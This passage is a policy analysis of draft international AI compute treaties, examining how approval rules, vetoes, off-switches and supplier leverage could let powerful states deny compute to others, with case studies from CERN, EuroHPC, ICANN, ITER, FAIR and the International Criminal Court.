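The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues would let either the United States or China block a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The run could start only after inspectors representing both countries, present at the facility, had approved it in writing, and either side could demand changes.

The inspectors have to check that the run uses only AI techniques from an approved list, and the treaty's technical body may refuse a run if it cannot see enough of the data. But the draft does not limit refusals to these grounds, set a deadline for an answer, or require inspectors to give a reason. The easiest way to stop a rival's training run is therefore to leave the form unsigned, and the applicant would see only that its file was still under review.

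The commentary on this article contradicts it by describing the rule as "reporting but not approval". If the commentary is right, a member could begin training once it had filed its report, and only a later order to pause could stop it. Scher and colleagues say they are not well versed in international law and offer their text as an illustration, so the missing deadline may be an oversight.

The technical body keeps the list of approved techniques, judges whether access to data is sufficient and grants exemptions. It is supervised by the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China. The Council can act only by consensus, but any one member can veto the technical body's decisions. A veto can protect a state as well as harm it. If the technical body paused a run in a country friendly to China, for example, China could veto the pause. But China could not help if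 an inspector failed to sign, because that is not a decision of the technical body and cannot be vetoed.

Every other member therefore needs the goodwill of both the United States and China. The two powers also need each other's signatures for runs on their own soil, but if one refuses, the other can refuse in return. Smaller states can't retaliate this way because they have no signature to withhold.

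Refusal has a limited reach, however, because members may train below 10²² FLOP without permission and need no approval for each use of a finished model. A state that was always refused would fall behind in developing new models but could keep using the ones it had. The Director-General, who heads the technical body, may lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Lowering the thresholds would be a poor weapon against a single state, because they apply to everyone.

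*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sister text that shares many of the same articles, handles approval differently. A single international agency reviews the application, and the applicant may go ahead if the agency has not responded after 30 days. The agency can extend this period any number of times by announcing that it needs more time, but the applicant can appeal against excessive delay. A 15-member council sits above the agency, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members. It takes most decisions by majority.

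A hostile government could still stall an application under these rules, but it would have to win over the agency's staff or a majority of the council, and each extension would leave a written record. It would also learn less, because the sister text forbids the agency to share information about a declared run unless the run violates the treaty, whereas the MIRI draft requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China. Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because it can change the rules quickly and because they doubt that any agreement could work without giving those two countries outsized influence.

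### One application under the MIRI rules

Suppose an invented member state, Maravia, wants to train the X-ray model from the earlier example, at 5 × 10²² FLOP, on 64 new H100 chips. At half their rated speed, training would take about 18 days. Maravia has quarrelled over fishing rights with one of the two Council members, which would like to stop the project without admitting why. The MIRI draft gives this rival many opportunities to do so.

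| Stage | Who could stop or delay it | What Maravia would see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buying the chips | The exporting government, or the rival by vetoing approval of the shipment | A pending licence, or doubts about the route |
| Filing the application | The technical body | A request for more documents, with no limit on their number |
| Opening the hospital records | The technical body | A finding that access is insufficient |
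| Choosing a new training method | The rival, by vetoing its addition to the approved list | A notice that the technique is not on the list |
| Seeking an exemption for medical technology | The rival, by veto | A finding that the exemption needs more study |
| Starting the run | The rival's inspector | No signature, and no reason |
| Training | The technical body | An order to pause because of "worrisome" capabilities or behaviour |
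| Using the finished model | The technical body | An order to switch the chips off because it cannot verify their use |

Where the technical body decides, the rival would have to influence the Director-General, whom it can appoint or recall only with the other Council member's agreement. The rival's inspector, however, can block access alone by not signing the form. A government with that option might still prefer one of the other routes, because an argument about patient records looks more respectable than refusing to sign without giving a reason.

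Maravia could complain under the article on disputes, which requires the other state to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that fails, Maravia can turn to the Executive Council, but the Council needs consensus and the rival sits on it. Maravia would also struggle to name the rule that the rival had broken, since the draft lets an inspector withhold approval. Being treated worse than its neighbours would not prove bad faith either, because the draft allows the technical body to verify sites in different ways, depending on how sensitive they are and how likely they are to run AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that members might see this as unfair.

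If Maravia lost patience and started training without approval, its position would get much worse. The draft presumes that anyone who trains an AI without authorisation and outside the agreed limits is trying to build superintelligence. On a plain reading, this would cover an X-ray model. Any member could then invoke the article on Protective Actions, which range from cyber sabotage to seizing or bombing chips.

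Under this article, a state needs credible evidence, its action must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies it must first try milder steps, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must also publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The draft forbids states to use Protective Actions as a pretext for seizing territory, changing a regime, extracting resources or pursuing broader military aims. An air strike on a data centre for a small medical model would be unlikely to pass these tests, though sanctions might. The article on training has no similar ban on pretexts, so the draft does not guard against an inspector refusing to sign for political reasons.

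### Suspension, quotas and expulsion

The MIRI draft has no article on suspending or expelling members. Its closest equivalent is in the article on disputes. If the Executive Council finds that a state has violated the agreement, it can restrict the state's AI activities, make it give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. Both the United States and China would have to support the formal finding.

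This protects any state that has one of the two as a patron. It protects the two powers even better, because no rule prevents a Council member from voting on its own case. If the two powers agree, the remaining members have little recourse. The Council can amend the treaty by consensus, without ratification by the other members, so it could add an expulsion clause at any time.

A member that resigned in protest would lose its chips as well. It must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, along with its advanced chip-making equipment. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, to which Scher and colleagues belong, says members would deny supervised chips to states outside the agreement, restrict their supplies of raw materials for AI hardware and ban imports of their AI services. Under the draft, outsiders could still rent monitored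 chips in member states, but Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end this too. The team also describes access to the members' clusters as a "carrot" for joining, but once a country's hospitals and companies rely on those clusters, members could threaten to withdraw that access.

A 2026 proposal for an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) would let the organisation restrict a state's access to AI and compute in stages. The organisation would concentrate most frontier compute in a few secure sites, develop the most advanced models there and let members use them for approved purposes. A state would lose access to the most advanced models for a minor violation and to all advanced models for a more serious one. In the most serious cases, the organisation would also reduce the state's access to general compute. Each step would require more votes than the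 one before. Violations would include using AI dangerously and defying the organisation's decisions, for example by refusing inspections.

This gives a target more protection than the MIRI draft does, since its opponents would have to accuse it of something and win a vote. But a state that loses access to an IOCCR site may have few comparable chips of its own, whereas a member of the MIRI coalition keeps its chips at home.

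The IOCCR proposal also suggests quotas that would adjust each state's share of compute to its population and needs. Opponents who could not win a vote to suspend a state for a violation might still win support for a quota formula that gave it less compute, without accusing it of anything.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed European proposal. It describes a public laboratory costing €30–35 billion over its first three years. The EU and European Economic Area countries would found it with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. States outside this trusted group could become partial members, restricted to less sensitive work such as products that run in the cloud. A board of political representatives would make major decisions by supermajority, and each country's votes might depend partly on how much it had invested.

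Unlike Scher and colleagues, Petropoulos and colleagues want explicit powers to discipline members. They think existing institutions often lack such powers, and cite Russia's veto at the UN as an example. Under their proposal, the board could suspend a state's voting rights, restrict its access to sensitive technology and, in extreme cases, expel it. The grounds for expulsion include unauthorised transfer of technology and "deliberate obstruction" of the laboratory's mission. The second ground is less specific and could cover a member that repeatedly votes against proposals.

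They also suggest that membership criteria might cover democracy, human rights and the rule of law, with stricter standards for full members. If these criteria continued to apply after admission, the laboratory could exclude a country for how its government treated the courts or the opposition. This would be political denial by the definition used here, however good the cause, because the country could regain access only by changing its conduct at home. But the founders would have written the grounds for exclusion into the rules, and applicants could read them before joining.

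### Orders from a host state

Under the MIRI draft each state hosts its own chips, so no foreign host can order an operator to stop serving it. But the draft lets private companies keep their chips, so a foreign owner may still be a problem. If an American company owned a data centre in Maravia, the US government might be able to order the company to cut off its Maravian customers, even if the inspectors had no objection. Abecassis and colleagues advise their proposed partnership of middle powers to avoid both foreign-owned compute and compute in non-member states, partly because members could be cut off if geopolitical competition intensified.

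In a joint facility, by contrast, most members have to rely on machines in another state's territory. Abecassis and colleagues want a few core facilities, fewer than the number of members, and do not name the hosts. They argue that a group with differing interests would find it harder than a single state to withhold technology. This is plausible for decisions the group makes together, but a host can cut off access by itself. They mention a collaboration between the French computing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol, in which computing centres contribute to the same training process while each keeps control of its own data and machines. The more of a pool's work is organised this way, the less any one host can shut down, although chips concentrated in one place still perform somewhat better.

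The European laboratory would come closest to repeating SWIFT's situation. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend setting it up as a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body created under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. EU law would govern it, and Britain, Switzerland and Canada would have no vote on that law. Under the proposal, the laboratory could deny access even to companies from full member countries if they appeared on European sanctions lists or had worrying ties to governments it did not trust. The EU could add a company to a sanctions list, as it did with Iranian and Russian banks, and publish the order in its Official Journal, and the laboratory would comply.

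An intergovernmental organisation like the original CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, would probably be safer in this respect, because these organisations usually negotiate some immunity from their host countries' laws. Petropoulos and colleagues rejected this model because it would take too long to set up. They note that EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body and also a Joint Undertaking, began operating ten months after the European Commission proposed it.

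The IOCCR proposal does not choose a host, but it would start with existing large training centres and merge them over time. Since almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters are in the United States, most of the pool would initially be under American jurisdiction. The United States threatened SWIFT in 2018 even though SWIFT was a Belgian company, and other members would have to trust Washington not to threaten the organisation in the same way.

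### Remote off-switches

A remote off-switch would be the fastest way to cut off a state that has the chips on its own soil. The MIRI draft lists one among the methods that the technical body may use to verify how members use their chips. The switch would let the Executive Council disable chips "if compliance cannot be verified". Both Council members would have to agree, but they would not have to find a violation. A failure of verification would be enough, even if faulty monitoring equipment caused it.

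The technical body could also throttle chips. The draft allows it to limit their speed, numerical precision and data exchange rate to tell permitted work from forbidden training. A state might experience these limits as a general slowdown and find it hard to show that they were stricter than necessary.

In their comments on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues describe two stronger designs that their draft leaves out. One is a pair of killswitches with which the United States and China could each permanently shut down the other's clusters. The other is a licensing system in which new chips run only as long as several states keep renewing their approval. If a government used a killswitch, others would probably notice. Under the licensing system, it could stop the chips by not renewing its approval and blame the delay on an administrative problem.

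Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include both approaches in their plan for a "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Clusters above a set size could shut down automatically or on a remote command, and chips could require offline licences. The tools are meant to prevent dangerous training runs, and the researchers concede that some mechanisms that require hardware changes are not ready for use. Scher and colleagues expect designs that could resist a capable state to need two to five more years of development. Until then, a pool would have to rely on inspectors and on power switches inside the building, which the state that controls it could turn back on.

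The IOCCR proposal would let a minority of members trigger an off-switch. It uses a threshold of about 30% as an illustration but leaves room for a higher one, possibly above half. The 30% threshold is meant to be low enough that a coalition couldn't protect a dangerous project by refusing to act, and high enough to keep a handful of states from misusing the switch. This works if governments vote independently, but allies often vote together. If 100 states joined with one vote each, NATO's 32 members could trigger the switch alone, whether to stop a dangerous project or to punish an unpopular state.

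The switch's usefulness as a punishment depends on where the chips are. If each cluster belongs to a single state, as under home inspection, switching one off hits that state. At a shared site, it would also stop everyone else's work, much as shutting down SWIFT's servers would have stopped payments far beyond Iran. Boycott organisers would do better to close the target's account. Under the IOCCR scheme, this requires a separate vote, and the harsher steps require a broader majority.

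### Suppliers and their governments

AI chips wear out or become obsolete. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that a chip lasts four years on average, so a state that cannot buy replacements gradually loses capacity even if it keeps the chips it has. The MIRI Technical Governance Team counts on this process to shrink the stock of chips outside its coalition. Besides Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, it points to the three companies that dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A government with authority over any of these companies could delay a shipment. The customer would see a pending export licence or a long waiting list, both of which are common without a political motive.

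Membership in the MIRI coalition would offer some protection, because sales of AI chips between members have a "presumption of approval", so the technical body should allow them unless it has a reason not to. However, the draft only forbids unauthorised sales and does not oblige anyone to sell. The Council may also cap annual world chip production, which would leave more customers competing for fewer chips.

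The rules for chip-making equipment are stricter. Each sale needs the consensus of the Council, which must weigh the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or later leave the agreement. Either power could therefore block a sale because it expected the buyer to do one of these things, and the buyer could hardly prove otherwise.

The state could not easily get around a cutoff by developing its own technology. The draft treaty restricts research into more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them, because such advances would make hidden clusters easier to build. That is a good safety reason, but the restriction would also tend to preserve the present suppliers' position for as long as the treaty lasted.

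Repairs and software give suppliers further leverage. Under the draft, a broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body has arranged to certify its destruction, and owners may not salvage or resell its parts without express permission. A state that had lost its supplier would therefore need permission to strip some of its machines for parts to keep others running. Scher and colleagues also suggest packaging location-tracking software with essential security updates, to encourage owners to install it. If a supplier withheld these updates, the state's chips would keep running, and the state might notice nothing until an attacker exploited a flaw that other owners had already fixed.

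A pool of middle powers would share this dependence. Abecassis and colleagues designed theirs largely to protect members from American and Chinese pressure, but they acknowledge that it would run on American-made chips and that their plan assumes continued access to advanced hardware. To reduce this reliance, members would have to invest in their own semiconductor industry alongside the pool. Until they did, the United States could slow the supply of chips to all of them, though it could not easily turn one member against another.

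### Legal grounds for exclusion

The agreement would permit many of these moves, so they would need no special legal justification. General international law matters when governments want to exclude a state to which they have promised access. The two main grounds it provides are a UN Security Council decision and a material breach of the treaty.

Under Article 41 of the UN Charter, the Security Council can order measures short of armed force, including a complete or partial interruption of economic relations and communications. The article's list of examples, which includes railways and the telegraph, is open-ended, so the Council could include compute. It must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. UN members then have to carry out its decision, and under Article 103 this duty overrides their obligations under other treaties, including any promise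 to provide compute.

Article 41 of the UN Charter is the strongest ground for political denial, since the offence need not involve AI. A state that seized its neighbour's island could lose its access to pooled compute for that alone. Leaving the compute treaty would not protect it. Scher and colleagues note that the Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, although North Korea had already withdrawn from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The practical obstacle is that a resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. Each of these five could therefore block a measure against itself or a state it was determined to protect.

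The other ground is Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A breach is material if a state repudiates a treaty without justification or violates a provision essential to its object or purpose. The other parties may then unanimously suspend or end the treaty in their relations with the offender. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty towards the offender on its own. Under a treaty where a single breach radically changes every party's position, such as a disarmament treaty, any other party may suspend its own obligations. The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law.

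Hiding a large cluster would almost certainly be a material breach of a treaty like the MIRI draft, but filing a report a week late would not. Seizing an island would not count either, because Article 60 requires a breach of the compute treaty itself. A government that wanted to use Article 60 to punish a state for something else would have to accuse that state of violating the compute treaty.

Suspending the treaty also releases the offender from its obligations towards the states that suspend it. This makes sense for a trade agreement, but under a treaty against dangerous training it would free the state that the other members trust least. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by including penalties in the treaty itself and by keeping states that withdraw subject to Protective Actions.

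The law of state responsibility also allows countermeasures, a narrower option. A state that has suffered an unlawful act may temporarily withhold something it owes the wrongdoer, as long as the response is proportionate and stops when the wrong does. The country that lost its island could take countermeasures, but lawyers disagree about whether its allies could too.

If an inspector refused without giving a reason, a state like Maravia could rely only on the principle that parties must perform treaties in good faith. It could point to the preamble of the MIRI draft, which mentions preserving access to the benefits of AI, and argue that an inspector who withholds a signature over fishing rights is abusing the power. The Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the draft's models, encourages states to take disputes to the International Court of Justice, but the draft's articles mention no court.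 Maravia would have to make its case to the Executive Council and prove the inspector's motive, even though the inspector was not required to give a reason.

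## How other shared institutions responded to pressure to exclude a state

Maravia could learn from the treaty who was allowed to refuse its application, but not how an approval authority would behave when a powerful government, or a large group of angry ones, wanted a state cut off. The closest evidence is how existing institutions have behaved. In 2018, SWIFT gave way to a government that had no formal authority over it. Other shared institutions have faced similar demands, most of them after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and have responded in quite different ways.

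### CERN and Russia

A council of government representatives runs CERN. Russia had observer status but was never a member, and scientists from Russian institutes worked on CERN's experiments under a cooperation agreement. Many of the governments that were imposing sanctions on Russia also had votes on the Council, so nobody outside CERN had to demand Russia's exclusion.

CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022), a Council resolution from June of that year, lists the steps the Council had already taken. On 8 March, twelve days after Russia invaded Ukraine, it suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutions. On 25 March it stopped granting contracts to newcomers from those institutions and commended CERN's managers for suspending exchanges of money, materials and staff. In June it declared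 that it intended to end the cooperation agreement. The Council's stated reason was that aggression by one country against another "runs against the values for which the Organization stands".

CERN could end its cooperation with Russia and Belarus without a power of expulsion. The agreement ran for five years from 2019 and renewed itself unless one side gave six months' written notice, so the Council could decline to renew it by a two-thirds majority of all member states. In December 2023 the Council confirmed its decision not to renew, and cooperation ended on 27 June 2024 for Belarus and on 30 November 2024 for Russia, according to CERN (2023). Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that the experimental teams had already decided on their own, in spring 2023, to leave the names of Russian institutes off their author lists.

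The exclusion had two large gaps. CERN cut its ties with institutions but kept working with Russian and Belarusian scientists employed elsewhere. In Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties*, CERN spokesman Arnaud Marsollier said that fewer than 500 of about 17,000 researchers would have to stop, and estimated that around 90 Russians had moved to other laboratories and could carry on.

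The other gap was the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, near Moscow. JINR is an international organisation whose members include North Korea and states in Central Asia and the Caucasus, and it had its own agreement with CERN. In June 2024 the Council voted on ending that agreement, but the proposal fell short of two-thirds. Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* reports that many countries abstained and that only Hungary clearly opposed the exclusion. If the rule counted all member states, as it had for the Russian agreement, an abstention had the same effect as a vote to keep the agreement. CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*, a notice to affected researchers, says the limits of March 2022 stayed in force. Marsollier called the remaining relations symbolic.

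The attempt to exclude JINR failed even though it had a stronger safety argument than the exclusion of Russia. Borys Grynyov, Ukraine's delegate, argued that Russia dominated JINR and that some of its research had military uses. President Putin had visited Dubna that month and praised the institute's work as important for Russia's security. The Council had ended the main agreement with Russia because of the invasion, without finding that any particular experiment was dangerous. That was political denial under the definition used here, though most of the Council would no doubt have considered it deserved.

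### Switzerland and European supercomputing

Switzerland is outside the EU but deals with it through many separate agreements, which the EU wanted to bring under a single framework. Seven years of talks on that framework ended without a deal on 26 May 2021. Swissinfo's *Swiss president* reports that when the European Commission opened its €95 billion research programme, Horizon Europe, to applications the following month, Switzerland was missing from a provisional list of 18 eligible non-EU countries.

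The Commission then told the Swiss government that it would treat Switzerland as a "non-associated third country". Swissinfo's *EU confirms Swiss ‘third country’ status for research projects* explains that Swiss researchers could still join some projects if their own government paid. They could no longer compete for grants from the European Research Council, the most prestigious part of the programme, or take part in the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships and the European Innovation Council. Année Politique Suisse's *Projekteingaben für Horizon Europe eröffnet*, an entry in a chronicle of Swiss politics, records that the Commission set conditions for readmission, including payment of a second "cohesion billion", a Swiss contribution to poorer EU members. Neither the restrictions nor the conditions were related to the quality or risks of Swiss research.

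The EU was also able to exclude Switzerland without expelling it. Each research programme lasts seven years, and a non-member needs a new agreement to join the next one. The Commission could therefore exclude Switzerland by not concluding an agreement, and could fairly answer complaints by saying that no outsider has a right to association. Whether this was coercion or ordinary hard bargaining is arguable. But the EU would have lifted the exclusion if Switzerland had changed its policy on other matters, and the earlier sections used that test to distinguish political denial from a safety refusal.

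The dispute is relevant to pooled compute because it affected EuroHPC, whose members buy and share large supercomputers. Switzerland's losses there were narrower than people often assume.

Switzerland was a member of EuroHPC in 2019 and 2020, according to Bamert (2025), in *Digital Europe Programme now open to Switzerland*. Its membership thus ended before the framework talks collapsed, and the dispute kept it from rejoining. It lost its place in a body that was still buying new machines. Swiss organisations also could not apply for EuroHPC grants financed by the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's fund for computing and AI, which opened to them only in 2025. According to Data Center Dynamics' *UK joins European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*, joining gave Britain access to EuroHPC's machines and the right to apply for research funding on supercomputing. That is a fair guide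 to what Switzerland gave up, although it is harder to establish how far individual Swiss researchers could still apply for the time that EuroHPC itself allocates on the older machines.

Swiss academics kept a share of at least one EuroHPC machine, LUMI in Finland. The university ETH Zurich and CSCS, the Swiss national supercomputing centre, belonged to the Finnish-led group that won the contract for LUMI in 2019 (CSCS, 2019). Switzerland was already outside EuroHPC when LUMI started work in 2022 as Europe's most powerful supercomputer, but Swiss academics still used it. LUMI's *Call for resources open for Swiss researchers* invited them to apply by 31 October 2024 for the Swiss share of LUMI-G, the part of the machine with the graphics processors that AI work needs. They could also apply for time on the part with ordinary processors, according to LUMI's *Users in Switzerland*.

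So the EU closed the next round of machines to Switzerland but did not take away its computing time on LUMI, which Switzerland had helped to procure. Swiss institutions had feared worse. Bamert writes that in a 2019 government survey, they agreed that exclusion would have serious consequences and would shut them out of the European supercomputing ecosystem. The most likely explanation is that Switzerland's share of LUMI depended on its part in the consortium, not on current membership of EuroHPC.

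Swissinfo's *European research access vital for Swiss universities* reports that the Swiss government planned to provide CHF290 million to make up for lost Horizon grants. The federal technology institutes, including ETH Zurich, objected that the money could not replace lost contacts or a place in European space and quantum projects.

Switzerland regained access after agreeing a new set of treaties with the EU. On 31 March 2025 the Commission cleared Swiss organisations for restricted calls, including those of EuroHPC, according to *Digital Europe Programme*, a page by the Swiss research secretariat SERI. The two sides signed the agreement on 10 November 2025 and backdated it to 1 January. Swissinfo puts the cost of participation at around CHF600 million. Switzerland will host one of 13 new EuroHPC "AI Factory antennas", which link national users to the larger AI centres, according to GGBA's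 *Switzerland joins European AI Factory network with new HEARTS antenna*.

The readmission is partial and insecure. SERI's *Swiss participation in the Horizon package 2021–2027* (2025) explains that the Digital Europe Programme's calls on cybersecurity and semiconductors remain closed to Switzerland, and that the agreement applies only provisionally until both sides ratify the wider treaty package. The Swiss AI researcher Andrea Rizzoli told Swissinfo that if the package failed, Switzerland would be back where it started.

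### ICANN and Ukraine's request

ICANN, a non-profit based in California, coordinates the internet's system of names. To reach an address ending in .ru, a computer needs to find the servers that hold the records for .ru, and ICANN helps maintain the master list of those servers' locations. If ICANN deleted Russia's entry, addresses ending in .ru would stop working around the world as stored copies of the list expired.

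On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's invasion began, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's internet domains. The Independent's *Russia to remain on internet as authorities refuse Ukraine’s demand* reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, the deputy prime minister, and Andrii Nabok, Ukraine's representative at ICANN, wanted .ru, .su and the Cyrillic .рф revoked permanently or temporarily. CircleID's *Ukrainian Representatives to ICANN Ask for Russia’s Domain to Be Revoked* reports that they also asked ICANN to help cancel the security certificates of Russian sites and to shut down servers in Moscow and St Petersburg that hold copies of the master list of top-level domains. Ukraine separately asked RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in the region, to withdraw those used by its Russian members.

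ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused Ukraine's request to pull Russian internet domains on 2 March. He wrote that, for national domains, ICANN mostly checks requests from authorised parties in the country concerned, and that the agreed global policies give it no power to disconnect a domain unilaterally. Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask* also quotes him as saying "we have no sanction-levying authority" and reports his statement that ICANN acts to keep the internet's workings out of politics. InternetNews.me's *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains* (2022) noted that RIPE NCC's board had also reaffirmed its neutrality.

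ICANN's refusal is the clearest among these cases, but an approval authority could not easily copy it. Marby's argument depended on ICANN's job being clerical, since it checks that a request comes from the right people and does not judge what Russians do with their domains. An approval authority would exist to judge what states do with their chips and to stop some of them, so its director could hardly say that refusing service was beyond its mission. At most, the director could say that the treaty allowed refusals only on safety grounds, but that would be untrue under the MIRI draft.

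Ukraine's demand that ICANN remove .ru was also a weak test of ICANN's ability to resist pressure, because Ukraine had a great deal of sympathy but no legal power over ICANN. SWIFT had for years turned down campaigners who likewise had no legal power over it. If the American government had ordered the removal, ICANN would have had to defend a refusal in an American court.

### ITER and FAIR, where Russia could not be expelled

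Russia is still a full member of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. The other members are China, India, Japan, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the EU's nuclear energy community. According to Science|Business' *ITER faces further delays if key parts stuck in Russia*, EU sanctions against Russia have long contained an explicit exception for the project.

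The founding treaty, which EUR-Lex publishes, explains much of this. It lets members withdraw after ten years but provides no way to expel one. A White House spokesperson made the same point in 2022, as Ambrose reported for the American Physical Society. An amendment needs the Council's unanimous recommendation and ratification by every party, so Russia would have to ratify a clause allowing its own expulsion. The members could end the whole agreement, but only if all of them agreed. Euratom, which perhaps has the strongest reason to want Russia out, is the only member that cannot withdraw, because the treaty bars the host party from doing so.

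Russia also supplies parts and materials that ITER needs. According to ITER, Europe bears 45.6% of the construction cost and each of the other members 9.1%, and they deliver nine-tenths of these contributions as components rather than money. Science|Business describes Russia as a key supplier of niobium-tin, a superconducting material for the reactor's magnets. If a member leaves, the rest can cover its cash contributions, but a missing magnet part has to come from a new factory, which delays every later step.

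Members of the European Parliament have challenged Russia's membership of ITER. Teodorescu Måwe's *Russia's involvement in ITER* (2025) called it deeply problematic but accepted that nobody could exclude one party without endangering the project. In July 2025 the EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, confirmed that Russia could not be excluded, according to *International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor* on Leave Russia, a campaign group's record of organisations still working with Russia. Ukrainian critics are less patient, and European Pravda's *Why Russia still cooperates with Europeans in the nuclear sector* (2026) complains that Russia takes part in sensitive projects as though they had no connection with the war. The critics have a point about the project's dependence on Russia, which should shrink as Russia delivers its remaining parts, but the lack of an expulsion clause would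 protect Russia just as well afterwards.

ITER's cooperation with Russia has deepened. In AFP's *Fusion project with Russia faces 'rough sea'* (2024), ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, said the project would continue despite difficulties. In June 2026 he signed a new agreement with Russia's Kurchatov Institute on joint research and training (ITER, 2026). That September, Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026) described the EU's reliance on Russian expertise as a dilemma. On 2 December, Prime (2026), a Russian news agency, reported that Russians would take several posts in ITER's management.

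Switzerland lost its place in ITER when its association with Euratom, through which it had taken part, lapsed. According to ITER, the EU then regarded Switzerland as a non-participant in the construction. Although it was a friendly neighbour of the EU, Switzerland was outside the project for about five years, until January 2026. Russia stayed in despite heavy EU sanctions because it had signed the treaty in its own name, while Switzerland had depended on Euratom's membership.

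A signed agreement protects a state's membership in a shared institution better than it protects the state's access. The Russian state company Rosatom is a shareholder in FAIR, a particle accelerator under construction in Germany. FAIR reports that independent lawyers found no grounds in international or company law for excluding Russia. Rosatom therefore remains a shareholder, but FAIR cancelled its contracts with Russian suppliers, and Russia no longer helps build the accelerator.

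### The International Criminal Court and Microsoft

In all these cases, the pressure was applied directly to the institution that would exclude the state. A government can also apply pressure through one of the institution's suppliers, as happened to the International Criminal Court in 2025.

In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court, partly because it had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. The court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first person sanctioned. The order prohibited American companies from providing him with services, and this included Microsoft, which supplied the court's e-mail. The Netherlands, which hosts the court, had not joined the sanctions and had strong reasons to oppose them.

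In May 2025 the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's e-mail address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft responded that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. It said it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's "disconnection", but did not say who had disconnected him.

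The two versions conflict less than the headlines suggested. In both, Khan lost his account because of the sanctions, and Microsoft's denial concerns the court as a whole. It remains unclear whether Microsoft acted alone or the court switched off the account to protect everyone else's. The difference would matter for a compute pool, because an institution that disconnects one user to protect the rest has itself decided to yield, much as SWIFT did in 2018. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source German alternative.

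The case concerned one man's e-mail rather than a state's computing power, but it points to a form of pressure that the draft treaties overlook. A government that wanted a particular decision from an approval authority could sanction the officials who make it. An inspector might well hesitate to sign Maravia's form for fear of having a bank account frozen.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Host state | Rule on exclusion | Target's contribution | Could the body work without it? | Result |
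| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CERN and Russia | Switzerland and France | Two-thirds of members can decline to renew an agreement | Researchers, money and materials | Yes | Ended in November 2024 |
| CERN and JINR | Switzerland and France | Same majority | Limited research cooperation | Yes | Continued, with restrictions |
| EuroHPC and Switzerland | Luxembourg | Non-EU states need a new agreement for each programme | Money, expertise, part of LUMI | Yes | Shut out until 2025, kept LUMI share |
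| ICANN and Russia | United States | No power to disconnect a national domain unilaterally | Runs its own domains | Yes, at a cost to trust | Refused |
| ITER and Russia | France | None, and amendments need Russia's consent | 9.1% of costs, mostly in parts | Only with serious delays | Russia stayed |
| FAIR and Russia | Germany | No legal ground found | Shareholding and components | Apparently | Stayed as shareholder, lost contracts |
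| Microsoft and the court's prosecutor | United States (supplier) | American sanctions ban services to him | Fees from one account | Yes | Lost his account |

The need for the target's consent explains these outcomes much better than the host state, which explains little. France hosts ITER and part of CERN, yet the outcomes for Russia were opposite. CERN and the EU could both let an agreement expire without renewing it, which is politically easier than expelling a partner. ITER's members would have needed Russia's vote to exclude it.

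The effect of that legal protection cannot be separated from the effect of dependence using the table alone. A state that makes parts nobody else makes can also more easily demand a treaty without an expulsion clause, and ITER has both. FAIR suggests that the lack of an expulsion clause gives limited protection on its own, but it is a single case, and the Russian contracts may have violated sanctions anyway.

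The seven cases in the table are also not independent tests, because five concern one war and largely the same European governments decided three of those five. They are included because newspapers covered them. An institution that quietly shelved an unpopular country's applications, or a demand dropped in a private meeting, would have left little to find, and nobody has counted the shared bodies that never faced a demand. The cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how often institutions yield. They also provide almost no evidence about pretexts, because the bodies that excluded a state mostly gave their political reasons openly, and none of those bodies had an approval authority's power to refuse on safety grounds.

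With those reservations, an approval authority would probably face demands to cut off a member within days of a major war, as ICANN did. It would probably refuse a government that had no power over it, but would be less likely to resist its own voting members or a government that could punish its staff and suppliers.

Excluding a state would be easier under the MIRI draft than at any of these institutions. CERN needed two-thirds of its members to act once in five years, whereas either the United States or China could on its own refuse a state's next training run, and could do so again with each new run.

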